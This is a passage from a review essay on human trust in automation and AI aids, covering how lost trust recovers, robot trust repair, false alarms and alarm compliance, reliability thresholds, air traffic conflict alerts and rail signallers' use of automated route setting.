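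Seeing what colleagues choose may help even without seeing their results. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier combined simulations with experiments on 585 people. Participants chose repeatedly between safe and risky options, and could see what others in their group had chosen but not what those choices had earned. When the risky option was better on average, a moderate tendency to copy others led more people to choose it, because a minority who still chose it prompted others to try it again. In simulations where agents followed the majority very strongly, copying sometimes led fewer of them to choose the better option.

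A group's opinion of an option can become biased in the same way as an individual's, which Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe as a collective hot stove effect. Denrell gives the example of online reviews. Products with poor ratings attract fewer buyers and therefore fewer new reviews, so an undeserved bad rating lasts longer than an undeserved good one. An automated system with a bad reputation in a hospital could stay unpopular for the same reason.

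An employer can also make people use the system. This works in the hot stove case because each use shows how well the system performs, though everyone is worse off if the system turns out to be bad. Requiring use in some randomly chosen cases may be enough. Rich and Gureckis simulated a learner who received feedback on randomly chosen cases, and this learner developed no bias, even though it received feedback on only as many cases as a learner with selective feedback.

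In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, however, making the doctor obey the machine can deepen her distrust. If she has to follow it in every case, she sees its 90 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 patients but not the 810 healthy people it spares a biopsy. She can no longer do the biopsies of her own choosing that used to restore her belief in the machine, so she becomes certain that it is worse than she is. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this happens whenever action is warranted less often than the lower borderline, which is 27.5% in the example. Patients do better because the machine is more accurate, but she will probably abandon it as soon as she is allowed to. To correct her view, the hospital would need to tell her what later happened to the patients who had no biopsy.

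Occasional retries are a gentler option. An operator who gives the 80% aid five separate three-use trials, and judges each without counting earlier failures, has only a 3% chance of rejecting it every time. However, the 60% aid has a 70% chance of passing at least one of the five, and she will then use it until its errors show up. A poor memory can help her disregard the earlier failures.

People who learn faster need more retries. In one of Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's tasks, a safe option always gives 1 point and a risky one gives 1.5 on average. Suppose someone follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5, so each new result moves her estimate halfway toward it. Their formula implies that she will prefer the safe option in the long run unless she still picks an option at least 18% of the time when it seems half a point worse. With a learning rate of 0.1, she needs almost no such exploration,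 because one bad result barely changes her estimate.

Trying a distrusted system again is hardest to justify when one failure could kill someone. An operator who suspects that an automatic brake is unreliable can't responsibly test it on a train full of passengers, even if the result would be useful for later journeys. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on acting on the system's output. One way to get it is to run the system in shadow mode, where someone records what it would have done and scores it later.

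## Whether lost trust returns

An operator who has lost trust in a system might regain it by using the system and seeing it work. Her distrust might also fade while she has nothing to do with the system. Or someone, possibly the machine itself, might apologise, explain the fault or promise to do better. The four views predict different things for each route:

| View | More successful use | Time without contact | Apology, explanation or promise |
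|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust is a learned estimate | Trust returns to the system's reliability | No change under the delta rule; in memory models, some recovery if the system used to work well | Helps only if it contains news about reliability |
| Errors count for more | Trust rises but stays below the system's reliability | No prediction of its own | Helps if it makes the error count for less |
| Disuse is a choice with inertia | Trust can return well before use does | In Gao and Lee's model, trust drifts towards its starting level | Has to lift trust clear of self-confidence |
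| Disuse cuts off evidence | Trust returns, but only in people who go on using the system | No change | Helps if it leads to another try |

The views disagree most about time without contact, which is also where the evidence is thinnest.

### Harmless faults

Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the system's overall performance.

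An operator might reasonably react to a fault that doesn't affect the results, because it could be a sign of a worse problem. She would have no reason to react if she judged the automation only by its results. Suppose a controller lets 5% too much liquid through a pump, and a later stage corrects the excess. The product comes out right, but next month the controller may be off by 20%. A run of good products won't necessarily restore her trust, because the products were good all along. She needs to see the controller itself working properly.

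When people distrusted one function of a component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their trust in an independent component didn't change. This is fairly sensible, since two functions of one component are more likely to share a defect. If good performance also affects trust only within the same component, an operator who avoids one component can't regain trust in it by using the others.

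### Early and late faults

A fault may reduce trust more if it happens early. Poornikoo, Gyldensten and Vesin (2024) found this for faults of equal size when they simulated the trust of a person supervising autonomous ships, using a model in which trust and experience affect each other. They also tested part of the model on 30 people, who trusted the system less and thought it less reliable after a malfunction. Almost any model would predict that, so it does little to support the result about timing.

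The learning rules from earlier sections predict different effects on trust depending on when a failure occurs. Suppose an operator handles 50 cases and the machine fails once, on either the fifth case or the 45th. Her trust starts at 0.75 under both rules. In the Beta model, her starting totals are 3 for successes and 1 for failures, and each failure counts three times as much as a success. In the delta rule, her learning rate is 0.1.

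| Rule and timing of the fault | Immediate drop in trust | Trust after 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model, case 5 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Beta model, case 45 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Delta rule, case 5 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Delta rule, case 45 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

In the Beta model, the early fault lowers trust about four times as much as the late one when it occurs, but the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Under the delta rule, the late fault lowers trust more, both immediately and at the end. So neither rule explains how an early fault could lastingly reduce the trust of someone who keeps using the machine.

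An early failure can have a lasting effect on an operator who stops using the machine. An operator who quits when the machine's success rate drops below 70% will quit if it fails on her first case, when its record is zero out of one, but not if it first fails on her 45th, when its record is 44 out of 45.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied AI agents, not people, and found that trust took longer to recover after two failures in a row than after two failures far apart. The effect was clearest in two of the six models.

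### Systems that get better

People do not always come to trust a system more as it improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge the dominant colour of images over 300 trials, with advice from an aid. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but their trust fell. It kept falling even after the aid became perfect, according to the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the study. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose too.

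With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so participants were right to distrust it at first. The lab suggests that they then stopped checking its performance. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had little chance of noticing that the aid had improved. This is close to what the fourth view predicts.

If that explanation is right, feedback should let trust recover. Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the test in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* with 80 people who learned the correct answer after every trial. Trust stayed roughly level, whether the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout.

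This result is hard to reconcile with learning from outcomes. Someone who counted every outcome equally would have put the improving aid's reliability at 50% after the first 50 trials and at 75% after all 300. Someone who followed the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would have ended with an estimate close to 100%. The result also fits poorly with the fourth view, because these people saw all the evidence they needed.

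One possible reason is that Holland and Neyedli asked people whether they could trust the system. In the vessel experiments analysed in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024), students instead estimated the aid's reliability, and their estimates followed its actual reliability. People may notice that a machine has improved and still be unwilling to say they trust it.

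The feedback may not even explain why trust stopped falling. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave 80 people no feedback and also found no change in trust. They counted how often people switched their answers to agree with the aid. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and decrease as it got worse. Neither trend was clear on its own, but the two clearly differed. Use may therefore recover somewhat while trust ratings stay flat, the reverse of the delay that the third view predicts.

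A bad first experience with an aid may still have a lasting effect. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people's accuracy followed the aid's reliability less closely if they had started with the poor version. That suggests they relied on it less throughout, though the study didn't measure reliance directly.

### People whose trust stays low

Average trust ratings can hide people whose trust never returns. Suppose a fault lowers each of 100 operators' trust from 80 to 40 on a 100-point scale, and operators use the machine only if their trust is at least 60. If 75 operators recover to 80 and 25 stay at 40, the average is 70, the same as if all 100 had recovered to 70. But in the first case a quarter of the operators don't use the machine, while in the second they all do.

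In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) looked for different patterns in how trust changed among 130 people doing a drone surveillance task similar to Guo and Yang's. The threat detector in the task was right in 62% to 70% of cases. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust in it.

Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model to each person's ratings. They then grouped people by how high their ratings were and how far the ratings strayed from the model's predictions:

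| Group | People | Typical trust, from 0 to 1 | Typical error of the model | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Typical trust here is a geometric mean, which gives low ratings more influence than an ordinary average. The Bayesian decision makers adjusted their trust gradually as the detector succeeded and failed. The oscillators' trust swung too widely for the model to track. The model described the disbelievers nearly as well as it described the Bayesian decision makers, but the disbelievers' trust was low throughout.

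The weights give reason for caution about the second view, because a strongly biased minority can make a whole sample look moderately biased against machines. Averaged over all 130 people, a failure weighs 2.57 and a success 1.64. But the largest group gave slightly more weight to successes, and the overall imbalance would disappear without the disbelievers.

Disbelievers may have distrusted the detector from the start rather than lost trust in it. Their average starting totals in the model imply initial trust of about 0.18, compared with 0.64 for the Bayesian decision makers. In a questionnaire before the experiment, they also expected less benefit from such systems. They saw every outcome, so missing feedback can't explain why their trust stayed low.

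Because they distrusted the automation, the participants checked the drone images themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. Each check took time away from a second task, so their total scores were 11% lower, although they were about as good at detecting threats.

Sorting people by their average trust can't distinguish someone who never trusted the detector from someone who stopped trusting it after ten trials. Researchers would need to compare each person's ratings before and after the same fault to find people whose trust doesn't return.

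### Apologies, explanations and promises

Much of the research on repairing trust concerns robots that speak to people after a failure. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an apology as an expression of regret and a denial as an attempt to shift the blame. An explanation is supposed to restore trust by giving people information, and a promise commits the robot to doing better.

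Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In the task where the robot delivered foam bricks, trust averaged 76.5 out of 100 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. After the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust rose to 65.6, a recovery of 44% of the loss. In the other task, where the robot reported how many bricks were in storage, the corresponding averages were 74.2, 54.1 and 61.8, a recovery of 38%.

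Every participant received the apology, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust would have returned without it. The recovery was also mostly in participants' opinion of the robot's manner. In the delivery task, warmth ratings returned to the high 70s after the apology, while competence ratings, which had fallen from the 70s to the low 50s, recovered only to the low 60s. The limited recovery in competence ratings was reasonable, because the robot had not yet shown that it could do better. The five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted it even less after its apology in this task, but five people are too few to say much about pessimists in general.

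Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, did include a comparison group. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot partner that refused a request for help halfway through. It told half of them only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the game continued. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10:

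| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

People who received no explanation regained about half their lost trust as they kept working with the robot. The explanation made little difference at first but helped later. Perhaps it led people to see the robot's later help as a sign of good intentions.

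The explanation had much less benefit on a longer questionnaire that participants completed before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. These falls are nearly the same size, but Webb and colleagues treat the explanation as a success on this measure too, because only the fall without it was statistically significant.

The robot in this game had refused for a good reason, whereas a machine that makes an error usually has no such defence. Even so, trust may be easier to repair after an error than after a deliberate choice. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, participants' partners led them into a hazard. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, the explanation repaired every measured aspect of its trustworthiness. When it explained that it had knowingly taken a faster, riskier route, people regained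 confidence in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and then offered an apology, denial, explanation or promise. After three mistakes, none of these fully restored its trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023). On the view that trust should follow the evidence, none of them should have, because an apology doesn't cancel the evidence of three mistakes. Webb and colleagues also suggest that the mistakes may have followed one another too quickly for trust to recover.

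Some attempts to repair trust can backfire. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used a simpler repair. Denials can also be worse than saying nothing. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did.

Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared some form of trust repair with no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood considers it too small to be of practical use.

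That may be too pessimistic about people who are close to returning. An operator in an earlier example stopped using the machine when her trust fell to 0.69, below her self-confidence of 0.70. If an apology raised her trust by 0.02, she would use it again, and its good performance could then restore the rest of her trust. That increase would be too small if her trust had to exceed her self-confidence by 0.27, the threshold that fit Gao and Lee's data.

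### Staying away from the system

The evidence so far comes from people who stayed in contact with the machine. For systems left unused, it matters more whether distrust fades during a period without contact, such as the 15 years when Washington's train operators drove by hand. None of the studies cited here tests this.

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* followed people's trust for several weeks but did not measure whether lost trust returned or changed between sessions. In the study, 53 people rated their trust while doing a visual search task with an AI's advice. A model with ten predictors, many of them related to delayed feedback, accounted for 65% of the variation in trust. Adding running totals of some past events raised this to 70%, which suggests that trust depended on people's longer history with the system as well as on recent events.

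Ratings collected over several weeks could provide a first clue. Researchers could compare each person's last rating before a break with their first rating afterwards, before the AI gave any new advice. A proper test would control what happened before and during the break:

1. Participants say how reliable they expect an aid to be. They then use it on a task where it is more accurate than they are. For half of them, it fails after a long run of successes, and for the other half, it fails at the start.
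2. Immediately after the failure, they rate their trust, estimate the aid's reliability and say how well they would do alone.
3. The experimenters randomly assign them to return the same day, after a week or after three months. During the longer gaps, half do the task by hand and half don't do it at all. Nobody sees the aid or hears about it.
4. When they return, they answer the same questions before seeing any new advice. They then choose whether the aid's answers or their own will determine their pay.

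If trust recovered mainly among people who saw the aid work well before it failed, that would support the memory models. If each person's trust moved towards their first expectation, that would support Gao and Lee's rule. If trust didn't change, that would support the delta rule. Comparing people who did the task by hand with people who didn't would show whether practice had raised self-confidence. The final choice would show whether people were willing to use the aid again.

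The experiment would have to be fairly large. In the earlier example, a memory model predicted that an estimate of reliability would rise from 0.80 to 0.89 over 30 days without use. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.20, the experiment would need about 78 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The experimenters would also need to track everyone who dropped out. If the people who most distrusted the aid were the least likely to return, average trust would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

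## When ignoring an alarm is justified

Losing trust in an alarm is often justified, because even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Lost trust needs to be restored only if losing it was a mistake. A manager may think an operator who has stopped responding to an alarm is careless, but the operator may have a more accurate idea of how reliable it is.

### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

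Suppose a real event occurs in one case out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of real events but wrongly flags 1% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases, it catches 99 of the 100 real events and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 other cases. So 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

The supplier can truthfully call this detector 99% reliable even though, as the operator complains, ten of every 11 alarms are false. The supplier's figure covers all cases, and in most of these the detector correctly gives no alarm, while the operator's figure covers only the alarms.

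Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often produce a low proportion of true alarms. The problem can be extreme in computer security, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to real attacks. They report that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming them by severity, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

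### When a response is worth its cost

Whether to answer an alarm depends on more than how often it is right. If $p$ is the chance that the alarm is true, $H$ the harm that responding would avoid and $C$ the cost of responding, a response is worthwhile when

$$p \times H > C.$$

This is the general benchmark for mistaken disuse, applied to a single alarm. For the detector above, it gives very different answers depending on how rare the event is:

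| How often a real event occurs | Alarms that are true | Respond if the harm avoided is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | 92% | 1.1 times the cost |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 2 times the cost |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 11 times the cost |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 102 times the cost |

Suppose a response costs $50 and prevents $1,000 of damage if the alarm is true. If 9% of alarms are true, responding prevents $90 of damage on average, so the operator should answer every alarm even though most are false. But if responding to a true alarm prevented only $400 of damage, the average would be $36, less than the response costs, and the operator would be right to ignore the alarm. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain that the body often produces pain, fever or anxiety without need because these responses do little harm compared with what a real danger could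 do.

$H$ is the harm that answering the alarm prevents, which may be much less than the harm the event could cause. If the operator would have noticed half of the $1,000 events in time without the alarm, answering it saves only $45 on average, which no longer covers the cost of answering.

An operator can also glance at a gauge before deciding whether to act on an alarm. Suppose a glance gives the right impression nine times in ten, whether or not anything is wrong. If the gauge looks normal, the chance that the alarm is true falls from 9% to about 1%. If it looks abnormal, the chance rises to 47%. A glance takes little effort, so it may be worthwhile even when the alarm alone doesn't justify shutting down the plant. An operator who glances at the gauge and goes back to work has not ignored the alarm, although a record of her actions would show no response.

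### Answering alarms as often as they prove true

Under this rule, an operator who can't tell one alarm from another should answer all of them or none. But Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. Only about 10% answered all of them or none.

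Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the standard example of two buttons, one that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 30% of the time. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who presses it on only 70% of tries wins 58% of the time.

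For an operator who faces 100 alarms, nine of them true, with each response costing $50, the totals are:

| Strategy | If each unanswered event costs $1,000 | If each unanswered event costs $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Answer 9% of alarms at random | $8,640 | $3,726 |
| Ignore every alarm | $9,000 | $3,600 |

When missing an event would do serious damage, matching (answering alarms at about the rate they prove true) is almost as bad as ignoring them all. But in practice some alarms usually look more credible than others, and an operator who answers the few most credible ones may catch most of the real events. Answering some alarms also lets her see whether they have become more accurate.

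People don't always answer alarms in proportion to how often the alarms are true. In Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton's *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, 60 students followed a moving drill with a mouse and earned three minerals a second. A tone indicated that a cart in a hidden window was full, and dispatching a full cart earned 100 minerals. The students answered about 97% of the tones, with no clear difference between groups that had very different false alarm rates.

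The rule may explain this result. If looking at the cart took two seconds, people lost six minerals by looking, so a tone was worth checking if it was right more than 6% of the time. The tones were right more than half the time. Zuniga and colleagues also attribute the result to how little people lost by checking. People may start to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability only when answering it takes them away from something they value.

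### Alarms and silence

So far, this has been about compliance with alarms. An operator also has to decide how much to rely on an alarm's silence, and false alarms and misses affect the two very differently. In the next table, the detector from the beginning of the section becomes worse in one way or the other, with a real event still occurring in one case out of 1,000:

| Detector | Alarms that are true | Silences that hide a real event |
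|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.0% | 1 in 98,902 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.9% | 1 in 94,906 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 7.4% | 1 in 4,946 |

Extra false alarms make an alarm much less informative but hardly change what silence means, so a sensible operator would respond by complying less. Extra misses have little effect on how informative an alarm is, but they make silence 20 times as dangerous, so the operator would check more often during silence. Work by Joachim Meyer in 2001 and 2004 suggested that people treat alarms and silence separately in this way.

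In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials but made opposite kinds of error. Students with an imperfect aid knew which kind to expect.

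| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were right | Response time when a true alarm sounded | Sensitivity in spotting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes failures from normal readings, where zero means guessing. The response time for the group without an aid comes from the corresponding failures.

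Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid answered its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid. They correctly trusted its silence less. False alarms affected how students responded to both alarms and silence. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to answer a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also kept the ball on target less well than the perfect-aid group while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though the aid's silence was always right.

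Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and make people regard the whole system as unreliable. This explanation is less convincing in this experiment than it might be elsewhere, because the students caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone aid missed. Dixon and colleagues also consider whether students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, but doubt it because the students responded slowly. Looking early would still have been reasonable, since the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 90% of trials and the safe range changed every time.

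Not every study finds that false alarms affect reliance. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, 88 people did a flying task while a second system gave them signals, and the false-alarm rate affected their compliance but not their reliance. False alarms clearly reduce compliance, but whether they also make people distrust the system when it is silent probably depends on the task.

The table shows that students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at spotting failures than students with no aid, so they would probably have done better with it switched off.

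### The 70% threshold

People in human factors often cite 70% as the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*. They took 35 data points from 20 studies, each comparing people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none, and fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to its benefit. The benefit fell to zero at about 70% reliability.

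In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that people performed better with aids that were 85% or 96% reliable, but not with one that was 60% reliable. For their task, then, an aid starts to help somewhere between 60% and 85% reliability.

The threshold has serious problems as a general rule. Reliability combines false alarms and misses, but the two aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had different effects despite being equally reliable. The aid prone to false alarms clearly made people worse at spotting failures, while the harm from the one prone to misses could have been due to chance. The threshold is even less useful for rare events. If a real event occurs in one case out of 1,000, a useless alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99% for the detector from the start of this section.

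A single threshold also leaves out how accurate people are without an aid. Someone who is right 55% of the time could gain from an aid that is right 65% of the time.

Aids that fall below the 70% figure can still provide useful information. In a task with two equally likely answers, an aid that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, and someone who gave its advice exactly the right weight would do no worse with it than without it, apart from the time and attention it took. People don't weigh advice that precisely, so the 70% crossover depends partly on how they use aids, and training or a better display might move it.

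People also make poor use of aids that are above the threshold. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with or without an aid. Their performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and they lost substantial accuracy as a result. So an operator may be right to ignore a poor alarm, but the same caution causes avoidable errors when the alarm is good.

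### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Students in laboratory studies have no past experience with the alarms, and missing one puts nobody's life at risk. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked in real work for a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people answer true ones late or not at all. They studied conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close together. Some investigators had partly blamed the effect for collisions.

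Wickens and colleagues analysed radar and alert records for 495 conflict alerts. They found that 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, as a cry-wolf effect would predict. But the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on almost the same set of alerts, adds that centres with more false alerts didn't have more cases in which aircraft actually came too close.

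The controllers seem to have ignored the right alerts. They could do this because they had the radar picture in front of them, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alarm was a second opinion. When a conflict was harder to visualise, they relied more on the system's silence as a sign that all was well and complied less with its alerts, which suggests that their skill at judging alerts has limits.

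The study compared only five centres, and their controllers may have differed in ways unrelated to false alerts. Even at the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true, a far higher share than with many alarms for rare events.

Other systems do much worse. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. The estimate relies partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it may count as nuisances some true alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system covering West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false.

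With two true alerts in 315, responding is worthwhile only if the harm avoided in a true alert is at least about 158 times the effort and risk of each response. A glance at the radar is clearly worthwhile when lives are at stake. Turning an aircraft without looking may not be, because the turn could bring it closer to other traffic. It would be sensible for controllers to check the radar before acting on these alerts, but a serious risk to stop looking altogether.

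### Noticing that a system has got worse

An operator can apply the rule only if she knows roughly how often the system is right, and that can change without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people notice such a change. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid that was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 training trials, the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points for the next 100 trials. Participants checked each of its outputs and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable overall.

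Tan and colleagues fitted a model to the time of each person's first report. For a typical participant, it implies these chances of having reported a failure by the end of the 100 trials:

| Reliability in training | No change | Fell by 5 points | Fell by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

People were slow to notice even the larger drop. After 20 trials, the chance that a person had reported it was only about 14% at either starting level.

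When the 75% aid had not declined, a typical participant still reported a decline 31% of the time. Such mistakes are easy to make because a run of bad luck can look like a fault. If errors occur at random, an aid that is right 75% of the time will make about 25 errors in 100 trials, give or take four. At 90% reliability the variation is smaller, about three errors either way, so a real drop stands out more. People also seem to have been slower to blame an aid that had started well. After 100 trials, participants had an even chance of reporting a decline when the 90% aid had dropped by 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 75% aid.

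An operator's judgement that a system has got worse is itself a kind of alarm, and when real declines are rare, many of these alarms will be false. If an aid lost ten percentage points of reliability in one period out of ten and otherwise stayed the same, a report of failure would be right only about 24% of the time for the 75%-reliable aid and 55% of the time for the 90%-reliable aid. An operator who stopped using a moderately reliable aid whenever she felt it had got worse would usually be wrong that it had, though the aid might still not be worth using.

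The aid's errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios and misses in the other half. Tan and colleagues' model combines the two, so it doesn't show which kind makes a decline easier to notice. Their participants were also watching for a decline, and operators who aren't would probably take longer to notice one.

### What a threshold trades away

Most detectors calculate how suspicious a case looks and sound an alarm if the result is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but causes more false alarms. Only a better detector or better information can reduce both missed events and false alarms.

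Zuniga and colleagues' four alarms illustrate the choice, because they were equally good at telling full carts from others and differed only in their thresholds. Suppose someone used the same settings to monitor 10,000 cases, 100 of them real events. The last column assumes that the operator matches, answering alarms at random as often as they prove true:

| Threshold | Events caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Events a matching operator answers |
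|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 91 | 1,485 | 6% | 5 |
| Fairly low | 85 | 990 | 8% | 7 |
| Fairly high | 75 | 495 | 13% | 10 |
| Highest | 67 | 297 | 18% | 12 |

If the operator answers every alarm, each step down from the highest threshold requires more extra responses per extra event caught than the step before. The first step requires 26, the second 51 and the last 84. A designer who thinks missing an event is 60 times as bad as having to respond to an alarm should therefore stop at the "fairly low" setting.

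Lowering the threshold can also free the operator's attention, because she has less need to watch for events that the alarm might miss. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that more frequent false alerts reduced compliance but improved performance on a simultaneous task. An alert system with four false alarms for every miss still helped people. But the ratio is much higher when events are rare. In the table, it ranges from nine false alarms per miss at the highest threshold to 165 at the lowest.

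If the operator matches, the designer's ranking reverses. The lowest threshold catches the most events, but she answers so few of its alarms that only five of the 100 events get a response, compared with 12 at the highest threshold. Lowering the threshold to improve safety may therefore reduce it, unless answering an alarm takes so little effort that people answer nearly all of them, as the students in Zuniga and colleagues' study did.

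## Whether people at work rely on automation and AI too little or too much

People rely on automation and AI both too little and too much. Experts who can see where a system falls short often use it less than they could, while people who never find out whether an AI's advice was right tend to follow it too readily. The evidence of disuse comes mostly from workplaces, where people know one system well and have to answer for the results, but the evidence of overreliance comes mostly from short experiments in which people met an AI adviser for the first time.

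### Stepping in and switching off

Rail signallers in Britain rarely switch off their automation, but they often act before it can. Automated Route Setting, or ARS, uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers supervise it and can turn it off, block it on one section of track, or set a route themselves before it does.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 signallers at four control centres over 24 sessions of 90 minutes, noting every five seconds what each signaller was doing. All had at least five years' experience with ARS, and only one chose not to use it. On average, they spent 9% of their time intervening, but this ranged from 1% to 19%. Differences in traffic explain little of this range, because signallers working at the same desk at the same time of day also differed widely.

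Balfe and colleagues count these interventions as disuse, but some were probably justified. The signallers agreed that ARS performs well when trains run normally but strongly disagreed that it copes well with disruption. Most also thought ARS was less competent than they were. If they were right, a good signaller should step in when the timetable breaks down. However, trains ran smoothly in 13 of the 24 sessions and almost smoothly in eight more, so disruption can't explain most of the interventions. The researchers didn't measure whether interventions reduced delays, so we don't know how many were mistakes.

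The signallers' understanding of ARS offers a better explanation. Signallers who intervened most said they trusted it less, understood it less and found it less predictable than those who intervened least. The two groups' ratings of its competence didn't clearly differ. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so a signaller who can't predict it has to either wait to see what it does or act first. This points more to a poor fit between ARS and a job that involves planning ahead than to a reaction to errors.

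The comparison is rough, with five signallers in one group and eight in the other. The questionnaire's 19 statements and the three kinds of activity studied allow 57 comparisons. About three would look significant by chance alone, and nine did. A lasting level of trust also can't explain why one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, at the same desk and with trains running smoothly both times.

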